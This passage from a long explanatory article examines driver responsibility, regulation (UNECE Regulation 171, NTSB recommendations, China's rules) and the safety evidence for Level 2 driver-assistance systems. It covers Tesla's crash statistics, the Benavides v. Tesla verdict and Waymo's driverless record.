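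Failures are also harder to recognise. If a driver has a stroke and the car hits a bridge, police may record the crash as medical or ordinary without asking whether a Level 2 system was on. Carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes that involve these systems, but they do not have to establish whether the driver lost consciousness beforehand.

Reporting bias can also make these systems look worse than they are. Tesla crashes attract more attention than similar crashes in other cars. Many successful safe stops probably go unreported, because a driver who wakes on the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing has little reason to tell anyone. Some drivers who crash may blame a system that was off.

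Even if the stories were all accurate, judging the technology would also require knowing how many drivers became incapacitated with the system on, including those who crashed, and what would have happened to them without it. Some would have stayed at home or called an ambulance, and others would have pulled over when they felt the first symptoms. Carmakers could provide much of the data for the count by publishing every safe stop their cars start, with the place, the outcome and, if known, the reason. Regulators could then check those records against hospital and crash data to count the drivers missing from the stories.

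## Who is responsible, and what the rules require

Carmakers, regulators and safety campaigners all say that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for it. This can mean that the driver has a duty to watch the road and the system, that they may be liable after a crash (ordered by a court to pay damages or convicted of an offence), or that they could have prevented the crash. The three usually go together in an ordinary car, because a driver who watches the road can avoid most collisions. But the driver of a Level 2 car can do everything the duty requires and still be unable to prevent a crash.

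### A driver with one second to act

Suppose a car is driving hands-free on a clear afternoon while its driver watches the road. The car suddenly swerves and, one second later, hits a lorry in the next lane. A surprised driver needs about 1.5 seconds just to start braking, so this driver fulfilled the duty to watch but could not have prevented the crash.

Liability depends on the country. In most American states, the lorry driver would have to show that the car's driver failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the crash. That claim should fail, which leaves the lorry driver with a claim against the carmaker for selling a defective product. In Germany, the keeper of a car is generally liable for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless. The keeper's insurer would pay the lorry driver and could then try to recover the money from the carmaker.

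The answers change if the driver was reading a message or had more time.

| | Several seconds to act | One second to act |
|---|---|---|
| Driver was watching | Kept the duty, and could probably have prevented the crash | Kept the duty, and could not have prevented the crash |
| Driver was reading a message | Broke the duty, and could probably have prevented the crash by watching | Broke the duty, but watching would not have prevented the crash |

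An attentive driver would have had the same crash as the driver who was reading a message when the car swerved. Most people would still blame the driver who was reading, and police could charge that driver for using a phone, but a court should assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened, as NHTSA has told Tesla to do for each red-light crash. A driver who watches for several seconds and does nothing is harder to excuse, although 28% of the drivers in Victor's experiments without automatic braking hit an obstacle after being told to supervise.

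Koopman distinguishes limitations from misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable boundary that the driver understands and can comfortably deal with, such as a system's inability to respond to traffic lights. Sudden swerves, violent acceleration and unexpected hard braking are misbehaviours, which Koopman treats as design defects if an ordinary driver could not correct them in time. On this view, the driver's duty to supervise does not excuse the maker of the car that hit the lorry.

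### What UN Regulation 171 demands of the car

The most detailed rules for Level 2 systems come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its vehicle regulations apply in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States or Canada. They require an authority to approve a model before the carmaker can sell it.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) leaves responsibility with the driver, even for a manoeuvre that the system starts by itself. UNECE accepts that a system may not recognise some conditions or obey every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver to compensate. But it also warns that drivers supervise less as systems improve, and acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering.

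UNECE tries to reduce this problem by requiring carmakers to ensure that whatever the system does remains controllable, even when it fails, and to allow for the driver's reaction time in the design. A car that swerved into a lorry within one second would break this rule.

A car may, however, fail to detect an obstacle. UNECE lets a carmaker sell a system that cannot detect some of its own limits if the carmaker documents each one and convinces the authority that the system is still safe, which it can do only for limits it knows about.

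Some of the rules address faults that the NTSB found in BlueCruise. The system may start only if emergency braking is working, and drivers may not set it to stay a fixed amount above the speed limit, whereas Ford allows up to 20 mph. A 0.2-second glance at the road can still count as paying attention again, as it did in Ford's software, but the carmaker must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

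UNECE says the regulation does not set requirements for drivers. Its statement that the driver remains responsible describes how the system is meant to work, while national law determines who pays damages or goes to prison.

### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself

UNECE has expanded what Level 2 cars may do three times in three years, counting a change that its working party sent to a vote in November 2026.

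| Version of Regulation 171 | Status | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | In force since September 2024 | Change lanes when the driver commands or confirms it, with hands on the wheel |
| 01 series of amendments | Binding since 26 September 2025 | Start manoeuvres by itself, or drive hands-free, on motorways |
| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026 | Start manoeuvres by itself on other roads too, and during hands-free driving on motorways |
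| Supplement to the 01 series | Sent to a vote in November 2026 | Drive hands-free on roads that resemble motorways |

The United Nations (2025) gives the date for the 01 series, and GlobalAutoRegs (2024) summarises its contents. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of the 02 series. The 01 series became binding six months after UNECE notified governments of it. On a similar timetable, the 02 series would come into force around the start of 2027.

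The motorway-like roads in the supplement have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a barrier between opposing directions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They have no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level. Unlike on motorways, cyclists and pedestrians may be allowed, so a hands-free car could come up behind a bicycle.

Regulation 171 requires the system to give at least three seconds' notice, where possible, of a manoeuvre it initiates. In that time, a car at 130 km/h covers 108 metres, and the driver has to notice the message, check whether the next lane is clear and cancel the manoeuvre if it isn't. A sudden swerve would leave less time, but the driver did not choose the manoeuvre and may not have been thinking about the next lane.

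The changes met some resistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in January 2026 China's representative in the working party asked whether any evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair offered no evidence, and little could have existed, because the 01 series had been binding for less than four months.

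Norway welcomed stricter driver monitoring but worried that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring Level 2 too close to full automation. The European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, shares this worry. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) quotes its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, who says the human remains "100% legally responsible for every action the vehicle takes".

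That is too strong as a statement about liability, because a victim can also sue the manufacturer of a defective car. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. But Mütze is right that the rules leave the whole duty to supervise with the driver.

ETSC also says Europe is "driving blind" without a central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems. Carmakers do have to report safety-critical events to the authorities that approve their cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the 02 series. ETSC wants a dedicated EU road safety agency that would investigate such crashes independently and make sure carmakers do not mislead customers with names like "Full Self-Driving".

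### Distraction warnings in every new European car

The EU also requires a distraction warning in cars without any automation. The European Commission defines this as a system that helps drivers keep paying attention to traffic and warns them when they are distracted. The requirement has applied to new models since 7 July 2024 and, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), to all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026. In March 2026, UNECE adopted a regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

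A car can meet this requirement by warning a driver who looks away for too long. It does not have to stop if the driver ignores the warning, but Regulation 171 requires Level 2 systems to stop the car in that case.

### The United States: reports, recalls and no standard

American carmakers certify their own cars, so they do not need a regulator's approval before selling a Level 2 system. The cars must meet federal safety standards, but none of these sets a minimum performance for driver monitoring. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes and can press for a recall if it finds a defect, but it usually does so only after people have crashed. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers.

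The NTSB concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that NHTSA's database probably misses some crashes. It found that Ford's cars do not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, so Ford can be slow to learn that it has a crash to report. Other carmakers collect different data, and one with better data may appear to have more crashes.

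Federal law does not require a car to record whether its Level 2 system was on, either. After a crash like the one in Fairfield, where the driver claimed Full Self-Driving was on, police may depend on whatever data the carmaker chose to store.

### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot make rules. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the bodies that could act on them:

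- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can do.
- NHTSA should require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.
- NHTSA should require the cars to record whether the system was available, whether it was on, which alerts it gave and whether anything had failed.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances and detects a phone held in the line of sight.
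- Ford should make the same improvements to its own monitoring.
- Ford should require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise and stop drivers from setting excessive speeds.

The guidelines would be the weakest of these measures, because carmakers could ignore them, whereas a requirement from NHTSA would bind every carmaker.

The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, by 13 July. Federal law requires the Department of Transportation to reply, but not to agree, and Ford does not have to do either. In 2017 the NTSB had already asked the department to define the data that automated cars should record. The NTSB has now closed that request as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced it with the new one on data.

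The NTSB also repeated an earlier request for technology that prevents drunk people from driving. Congress had given NHTSA until November 2024 to write a rule requiring it, but the agency missed the deadline. The rule would matter for crashes like the one in Philadelphia, where prosecutors later charged the driver with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence.

### China's rules on combined driver assistance

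Chinese regulators call Level 2 systems "combined driver assistance". They tightened their approach after a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier at motorway roadworks in Anhui province on 29 March 2025, killing three students. By Xiaomi's account, the system warned of the obstacle and began to slow down, and the driver took over about a second later. The car still crashed, two to four seconds after the warning.

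In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and restricted the testing of unfinished software on customers. That September it published a draft mandatory safety standard, which would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and apply to new models from January 2027. China's representative at UNECE said in January 2026 that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while it developed its standard. A separate standard for assisted parking was due for approval by the end of 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

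Chinese law also holds the driver responsible. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a drunk man who had switched on the car's driver assistance, moved to the passenger seat and fallen asleep. The trial court had convicted him as the driver.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A misleading name can make drivers less likely to keep watch, because they may not realise how much of the driving is still their responsibility. In a 2019 IIHS survey, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of four rival names. Respondents judged by the name alone, so owners who have used a system may know better.

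California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2022. Tesla replied that it had always told customers to supervise. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to correct its marketing first.

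Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles said these changes were enough to avoid a suspension. Tesla still sued to overturn the finding.

In Europe, Regulation 171 forbids carmakers to describe a system in ways that would mislead customers about its capabilities or level of automation. Carmakers also should not use marketing terms that a national authority has deemed misleading. The German transport ministry's objection in October 2026 therefore mattered more than an ordinary complaint about advertising. Adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" improves the name, but customers must still believe the word in brackets over the words before it.

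### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car, travelling at about 60 mph, went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

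McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored them poorly and oversold the system. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Tesla blamed McGee alone because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. It also argued that no car of that time could have prevented the crash.

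On 1 August 2025 the jury found that Tesla had sold a defective car and had failed to warn drivers properly. It put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla owed only its own share:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla owed all of that, which brought its total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal, which would take the case to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

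McGee broke his duty to watch and could probably have prevented the crash by looking up. The jury accepted both points and still held Tesla liable for part of the harm, so a driver's negligence doesn't automatically protect the carmaker, even when the driver was overriding the system. But the verdict doesn't bind other juries, and two in California found for Tesla in Autopilot trials in 2023. Because McGee wasn't watching, the verdict also leaves open who is liable when an attentive driver has only one second to act.

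### Does agreeing to supervise settle the matter?

Before drivers can use Tesla's system, they must accept a touchscreen instruction to stay attentive and keep responsibility for the car. Other carmakers give similar instructions. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, helped develop Regulation 171 and describes the driver as "fully responsible" for monitoring the surroundings and the system.

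The industry has a reasonable case for holding drivers responsible. The driver chooses when to switch the system on, can switch it off at any time and is often the only one who can see that it has made a mistake. If drivers thought the carmaker would be blamed for every crash, some would probably watch the road even less. A person who reads email after promising to watch the road has also done something wrong, however tempting the car made it.

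But a driver can agree to a task without being able to do it. UNECE admits it cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand the instructions. People outside the car have not agreed to anything. Naibel Benavides Leon never accepted Tesla's conditions, so McGee's consent could not waive her claim to a reasonably safe car on the road.

Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, argues that holding drivers responsible is also unfair because regulators rely on their supervision when they let a Level 2 system perform less well than a Level 3 system. People are poor at supervising, so the car needs a camera to monitor them, and the camera cannot detect whether they are thinking about the road. Mütze asks why drivers should carry this burden without training when carmakers already sell Level 3 systems that relieve drivers of responsibility under set conditions.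 He wants hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres banned at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe.

Level 3 is not yet a full substitute, because the systems on sale have worked on far fewer roads. Mercedes-Benz, one of the few companies to offer a Level 3 system, left it out of the S-Class it updated in January 2026. A carmaker that could offer hands-free driving only at Level 3 might well not offer it at all. Moving liability to carmakers would give them a stronger financial reason to keep drivers attentive, but it would not make drivers better at supervising.

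### The Level 2 loophole

The carmaker decides a system's level, and much of the law depends on that decision. Koopman points out that many American states regulate only Levels 3 to 5. A company can therefore avoid those rules by declaring that a human supervises its car, even if the car drives like a robotaxi. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole and warns that a company might try to extend it to one remote supervisor watching ten cars at once.

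In late 2020, Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that its city-driving software was Level 2. Companies testing autonomous cars in the state had to report how often test drivers intervened, but the Level 2 label meant that Tesla did not. The label was consistent with the SAE standard, since drivers had to supervise. The problem is that the law bases the reporting requirement on the label rather than on what the car does.

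The difference is also growing internationally. In June 2026 UNECE adopted rules for fully automated driving that require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The manufacturer must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. A Level 2 system does not have to meet that standard, even if it makes the same turns on the same streets.

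Regulation 171 gives Level 2 its own approval process, so the loophole is much wider in the United States than in Europe. Koopman would close it by applying autonomous-vehicle rules to any Level 2 system that people could easily confuse with Level 4, and to any car that someone can control remotely. The second test is clear, but the first would cause arguments because regulators would have to decide, for example, whether a car meets it by stopping at traffic lights or must also choose its own route.

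### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

The examples in Elish's 2019 paper include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had not realised that a valve was stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a command to close, not whether it had closed. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

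An attentive driver blamed for a one-second swerve would fit Elish's description exactly. The case most often linked to the idea is less clear. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, but it also criticised Uber for failing to guard against complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

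Vasquez had a duty to watch and could probably have prevented the death, so "little control" doesn't describe her situation well. Elish's argument still has some force, because Uber had designed a job that people do badly and only the person doing it faced a criminal penalty. Vasquez and Uber can both deserve blame. The Benavides jury divided fault between the driver and the company, which answers Elish by showing that the law can hold a company responsible too when somebody has the money and evidence to bring a case.

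Another reply is that a driver's control begins before the final second. Suppose the car had already swerved twice that morning and the driver left the system on. The driver could not have stopped the third swerve once it started, but could have prevented it by switching the system off earlier. This argument applies only if the driver had some reason to expect trouble, so it gives no grounds for blaming a driver whose car had worked well for months.

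Experiments have produced different results on whom people blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged the automation more harshly than the human when either caused a similar crash. Participants in the two studies judged different situations, so both results may be right. In real crashes, blame also depends on which facts become known. Police can often establish within days that a driver was drunk or holding a phone, but evidence of what the software did may stay with the carmaker for months.

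## Whether supervised automation is safer, and when supervision could end

Carmakers often defend their Level 2 systems with crash statistics. These statistics bear on two easily confused questions: whether a driver using the system crashes less than a driver alone, and whether the system would be safe without supervision. A driver could stop watching the road only if the system were safe without supervision.

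Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once every 20,000 miles and the driver catches 99 errors out of 100. The car then crashes once every 2 million miles. If the same driver would crash once every million miles without the system, the system halves the risk. But if nobody supervised the system, the car would crash once every 20,000 miles, 50 times as often as the driver would without it.

Crash statistics for supervised cars show only how often they crash with a driver supervising, so judging when supervision could end requires an estimate of how many errors drivers catch. Waymo made such an estimate for its early test fleet in Arizona, which drove 6.1 million miles with trained drivers at the wheel. Whenever a driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. In 2020, Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo reported 47 collisions and minor contacts, including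 a few from driverless trips. Of these, 18 happened on the road, and 29 (62%) occurred only in simulation because a driver had stepped in.

### What US crash reports can count

Since July 2021, carmakers in the United States have had to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. The carmaker with the second-most reports had filed 99, and Ford had filed 35.

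Much of this gap comes from how companies learn about crashes. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of Tesla's reports came from this data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum post nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Level 2 systems are also common in other makes. Among 2023 models from nine large carmakers, not including Tesla, 54% had lane centring.

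The number of crash reports a maker files depends on how many miles people drive with the system on, how often they crash per mile, and what share of those crashes the maker learns about. Suppose two makers' cars each cover a billion miles with the system on. The first maker's cars have 200 serious crashes, and the maker learns of 180. The second maker's cars have 600, and the maker learns of 30. The second maker's cars crash three times as often, but the first maker files six times as many reports.

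Nobody can correct for this from the public data, because NHTSA does not collect mileage. The agency declined to add it in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), which describes the reports as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects. They can serve that purpose without mileage, since several similar crashes may justify an investigation. But they cannot be used to rank carmakers, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers not to treat them as representative of all crashes.

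Comparisons over time are also difficult. Since June 2025, carmakers have not had to report a Level 2 crash if its only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many of its reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

### A death in Clute, Texas

On 20 May 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Clute, Texas, went through a park fence, hit a disused swimming pool and caught fire. Its 23-year-old driver died. Police at first thought he had suffered a medical episode, and no local report mentioned driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* matched the crash to Tesla's report to NHTSA, which lists the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 104 mph.

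Tesla's systems do not normally drive anywhere near that speed on a street. The driver may have fallen ill and pressed the accelerator, in which case both the police and Tesla's record could be right. The speed could also be an error. The public cannot tell, because Tesla withheld the three fields that carmakers may ask NHTSA to keep confidential: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain. Without the software version, it is also unclear whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

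NHTSA receives the full reports, so it may know much more than the public. After the crash in Katy, Texas, the NTSB recovered the car's data and announced within four weeks that the driver had overridden the system. For the Clute crash, by contrast, the public knows that the system was on but not what it was doing.

Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* had matched nine fatal crashes to Tesla's reports by 15 October 2026. It reports that Tesla withholds the description in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. One of the nine crashes was in Batavia, Illinois, on 25 March 2026, when a Model Y turning left hit an oncoming pickup and a passenger in the Tesla died. The public record doesn't show whether the driver or the system initiated the turn. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active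 in a crash* adds that the time in Tesla's report doesn't fit the time police gave, which makes this match less certain.

### Tesla's miles per crash

With Full Self-Driving on, Teslas in North America have one major collision every 5.3 million miles, according to company figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. A major collision sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. The figure is based on 830 collisions in about 4.4 billion miles.

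The number means little without a comparison, and Tesla's advertising has compared it with the average American car. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they objected that Tesla had counted only airbag crashes for its own cars but, for other cars, all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. They also pointed out that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. Both choices would make almost any new car look safer by comparison.

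A fairer comparison is with Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calculated that this comparison reduces Tesla's claimed advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8 times, before allowing for any other problem.

Tesla has since published a more detailed comparison of this kind, the *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its request for exemptions from UN Regulation 171. The dashboard covers North America from January to October 2025, and the Dutch vehicle authority helped audit the data.

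| Type of road | Major collisions with Full Self-Driving | Per million miles, Full Self-Driving | Per million miles, driven by hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial (main through road) | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |

Across all roads, the rate is 0.20 with Full Self-Driving and 0.51 with manual driving, or 61% lower with the system. But drivers did 63% of their Full Self-Driving miles on highways, the safest roads in the table, compared with 46% of their manual miles. If the system had driven the same mix of roads as the humans, its rate would have been about 0.26, still 48% lower than theirs, so road type explains less than half of the advantage.

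Tesla could not adjust for differences in weather, traffic or time of day, and accepts that the figures do not prove that the system caused the reduction. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy and take over when it gets hard. Suppose that 90% of miles are easy, with 0.1 crashes per million miles, and 10% are hard, with one crash per million. Drivers use the system for half of the easy miles and none of the hard ones. Even if the system has no effect on safety, its crash rate will be 62% lower than the rate for manual driving, because all the hard miles are driven manually.

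The cars and drivers may differ too. The Full Self-Driving figures cover only cars with Tesla's newest computer, whereas the manual figures seem to include older Teslas. Owners who use the system may also be more or less careful drivers than those who don't.

Tesla's method of counting crashes probably also favours the system. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. If a driver takes over from a bad manoeuvre and crashes eight seconds later, the crash counts as manual driving. NHTSA uses 30 seconds, partly because drivers may be confused about whether the car is still driving. A longer window also includes more crashes unrelated to the system, so it would be best to publish results for both windows. Koopman adds that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, and knows of several fatal crashes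 for which Tesla says it received no data.

Full Self-Driving may make its users safer, but these figures cannot establish that. A randomised trial could show whether it does. Tesla can switch the feature on remotely, so it could give free access to a random half of the owners who don't have it. It could then compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not the system was on. Easy miles and careful owners would no longer distort the result, because both groups would contain similar people driving on similar roads.

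Even if Tesla's figures were completely fair, they would not show when supervision could end. Tesla attributes its low collision rates partly to drivers' ability to take over. With the same mix of roads, the rate was 0.26 with supervision and 0.51 for manual driving. If drivers prevented half of the major collisions that the system would have caused, its rate without them would be 0.52, about the same as for manual driving. If they prevented nine out of ten, it would be 2.6, about five times as high. Waymo's test drivers prevented 62% of contacts, though most of those contacts were minor and the drivers were trained professionals.

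### What insurers and crash researchers have found

Insurance data avoid some of these problems, because insurers record claims whether or not the system was on. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compare cars that have a feature with similar cars that don't.

Automatic emergency braking does well in such studies. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2017 that cars with it and a forward collision warning ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as cars with neither. But studies of Nissan and BMW cars that the two organisations published in July 2024 found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation to the crash-avoidance features prevented more crashes. Nissans with partial automation did have fewer crashes of some kinds, but the reduction was not concentrated on the motorways where people mostly use the system, so something else about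 the cars or their drivers probably explains it. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience rather than a safety feature.

The difference between the two technologies makes sense. Emergency braking is on for almost every journey, intervenes when a driver has already made a mistake, and gives people little reason to look away. The partial automation in these studies worked mainly on motorways, which are already the safest roads, and it encourages drivers to do other things.

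These studies could easily miss a modest benefit, though. If a fifth of a car's crashes would happen where and when its driver uses the system, and the system prevents 30% of those, total crashes fall by only 6%. That is hard to distinguish from chance or from a small difference between the owners. The cars were also several years old, with systems much less capable than those of 2026. The results are good evidence against a large benefit from the older systems, but weak evidence about Full Self-Driving, which people now use from door to door.

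In January 2017 NHTSA reported that Teslas' crash rate had fallen by about 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Quality Control Systems, a small consultancy, later obtained the data and found that they did not support this claim. The mileage was incomplete for most of the cars, and among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate had risen.

### How many miles would be enough?

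A company can test directly whether supervision could end by letting the car drive without a supervisor and recording the results. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles the car would have to drive, using the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

If the car's true death rate is F per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−Fn), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than the benchmark, the company needs n to be so large that a car at the benchmark rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

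e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0/F = 3.0/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance without a death. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Showing that a car is better than a human driver takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that if the car's true death rate were 20% lower, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating it.

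Tesla reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles in Europe with Full Self-Driving and had no collisions due to the system. At the North American rate for manually driven Teslas, a human driver would average 0.4 major collisions over that distance and would have none about two times out of three. The absence of major collisions is therefore weak evidence of the system's safety, and it reflects the engineers' supervision as well as the system's driving.

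Large fleets have made the distance much less of an obstacle since 2016. Tesla's customers drove 1.9 billion miles with Full Self-Driving in the ten months covered by the table. At that rate, they cover 275 million miles in about six weeks. But drivers were supervising the system during these miles. The miles can therefore help answer the first question, but can answer the second only if Tesla also works out what would have happened without each intervention.

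The calculation assumes that the death rate stays constant, that deaths occur independently of one another and that the test roads resemble those where people will use the car. A software update can change the death rate, so strictly the count should restart from zero with every new version. That would make the test impossible for a company that updates its cars every few weeks, and it is too strict for a small change. A developer can rerun old scenarios in simulation to check that the new version still handles them, but that version may fail in scenarios that nobody has recorded.

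Unforeseen situations also weaken the second assumption. Human drivers make different mistakes, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software. If the software cannot handle a new situation, such as an unusual kind of roadworks appearing across a country, many cars may fail in the same week. A long clean record beforehand would give little warning, and the Good-Turing estimate suggests that new kinds of event will keep occurring.

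Companies can learn sooner from more common events such as injuries. The same test needs only about 4 million miles for injuries, since there were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock did their calculation. But a car could have fewer minor crashes than a human driver and still have more fatal ones, for example if it parks perfectly but occasionally fails to detect a stopped lorry at 70 mph.

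### Taxis without a driver

Waymo's taxis provide the best evidence on the second question, because nobody sits in the driver's seat. They have three main ways of managing without a driver:

- **Restricted areas.** The cars stay within cities and roads that Waymo has mapped and tested, and the company can suspend the service in bad weather.
- **Stopping.** A car that cannot continue safely slows down and stops, or pulls over if it can. Its cameras, radar and lidar give it several ways to notice a problem.
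- **Remote help.** A car that is unsure can send a question to a member of staff, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around it. The car continues to do the driving.

The third of these works only when there is time to wait for an answer. If a child runs into the road, the car has to respond by itself.

Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record so far. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. The driverless cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, although the 85% figure rests on very few crashes. By November 2025 Waymo was reporting 79% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than human drivers, in figures that Koopman cites and considers much more careful than Tesla's. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo,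 found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo took part in all three analyses, but insurance claims come from people outside the company, and it would be hard to hide many of them.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles, too few to pass Kalra and Paddock's test even if there had been no deaths. By late 2025, its driverless cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but the American death rate also includes deaths in crashes that one of the drivers did nothing to cause. A fair comparison would count such deaths for both Waymo and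 human drivers or for neither, and would use the death rate on city streets like those where Waymo operates.

### When driverless cars get it wrong

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared for this, and its cars treated each dark junction as a four-way stop. But some cars also sent requests for remote staff to confirm what the cars had detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were slow. Cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

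Waymo had a workable solution for a single dark traffic light, but it had not prepared adequately for hundreds of cars needing the same help at the same time. In ordinary cars, each driver decides how to cross the junction, so a power cut doesn't create a queue for advice.

Stopping can also harm people who need the road. The Office of Senator Markey cites an April 2026 news report in which officials said five Waymos blocked emergency responders during a shooting. Crash statistics do not include such delays, however serious.

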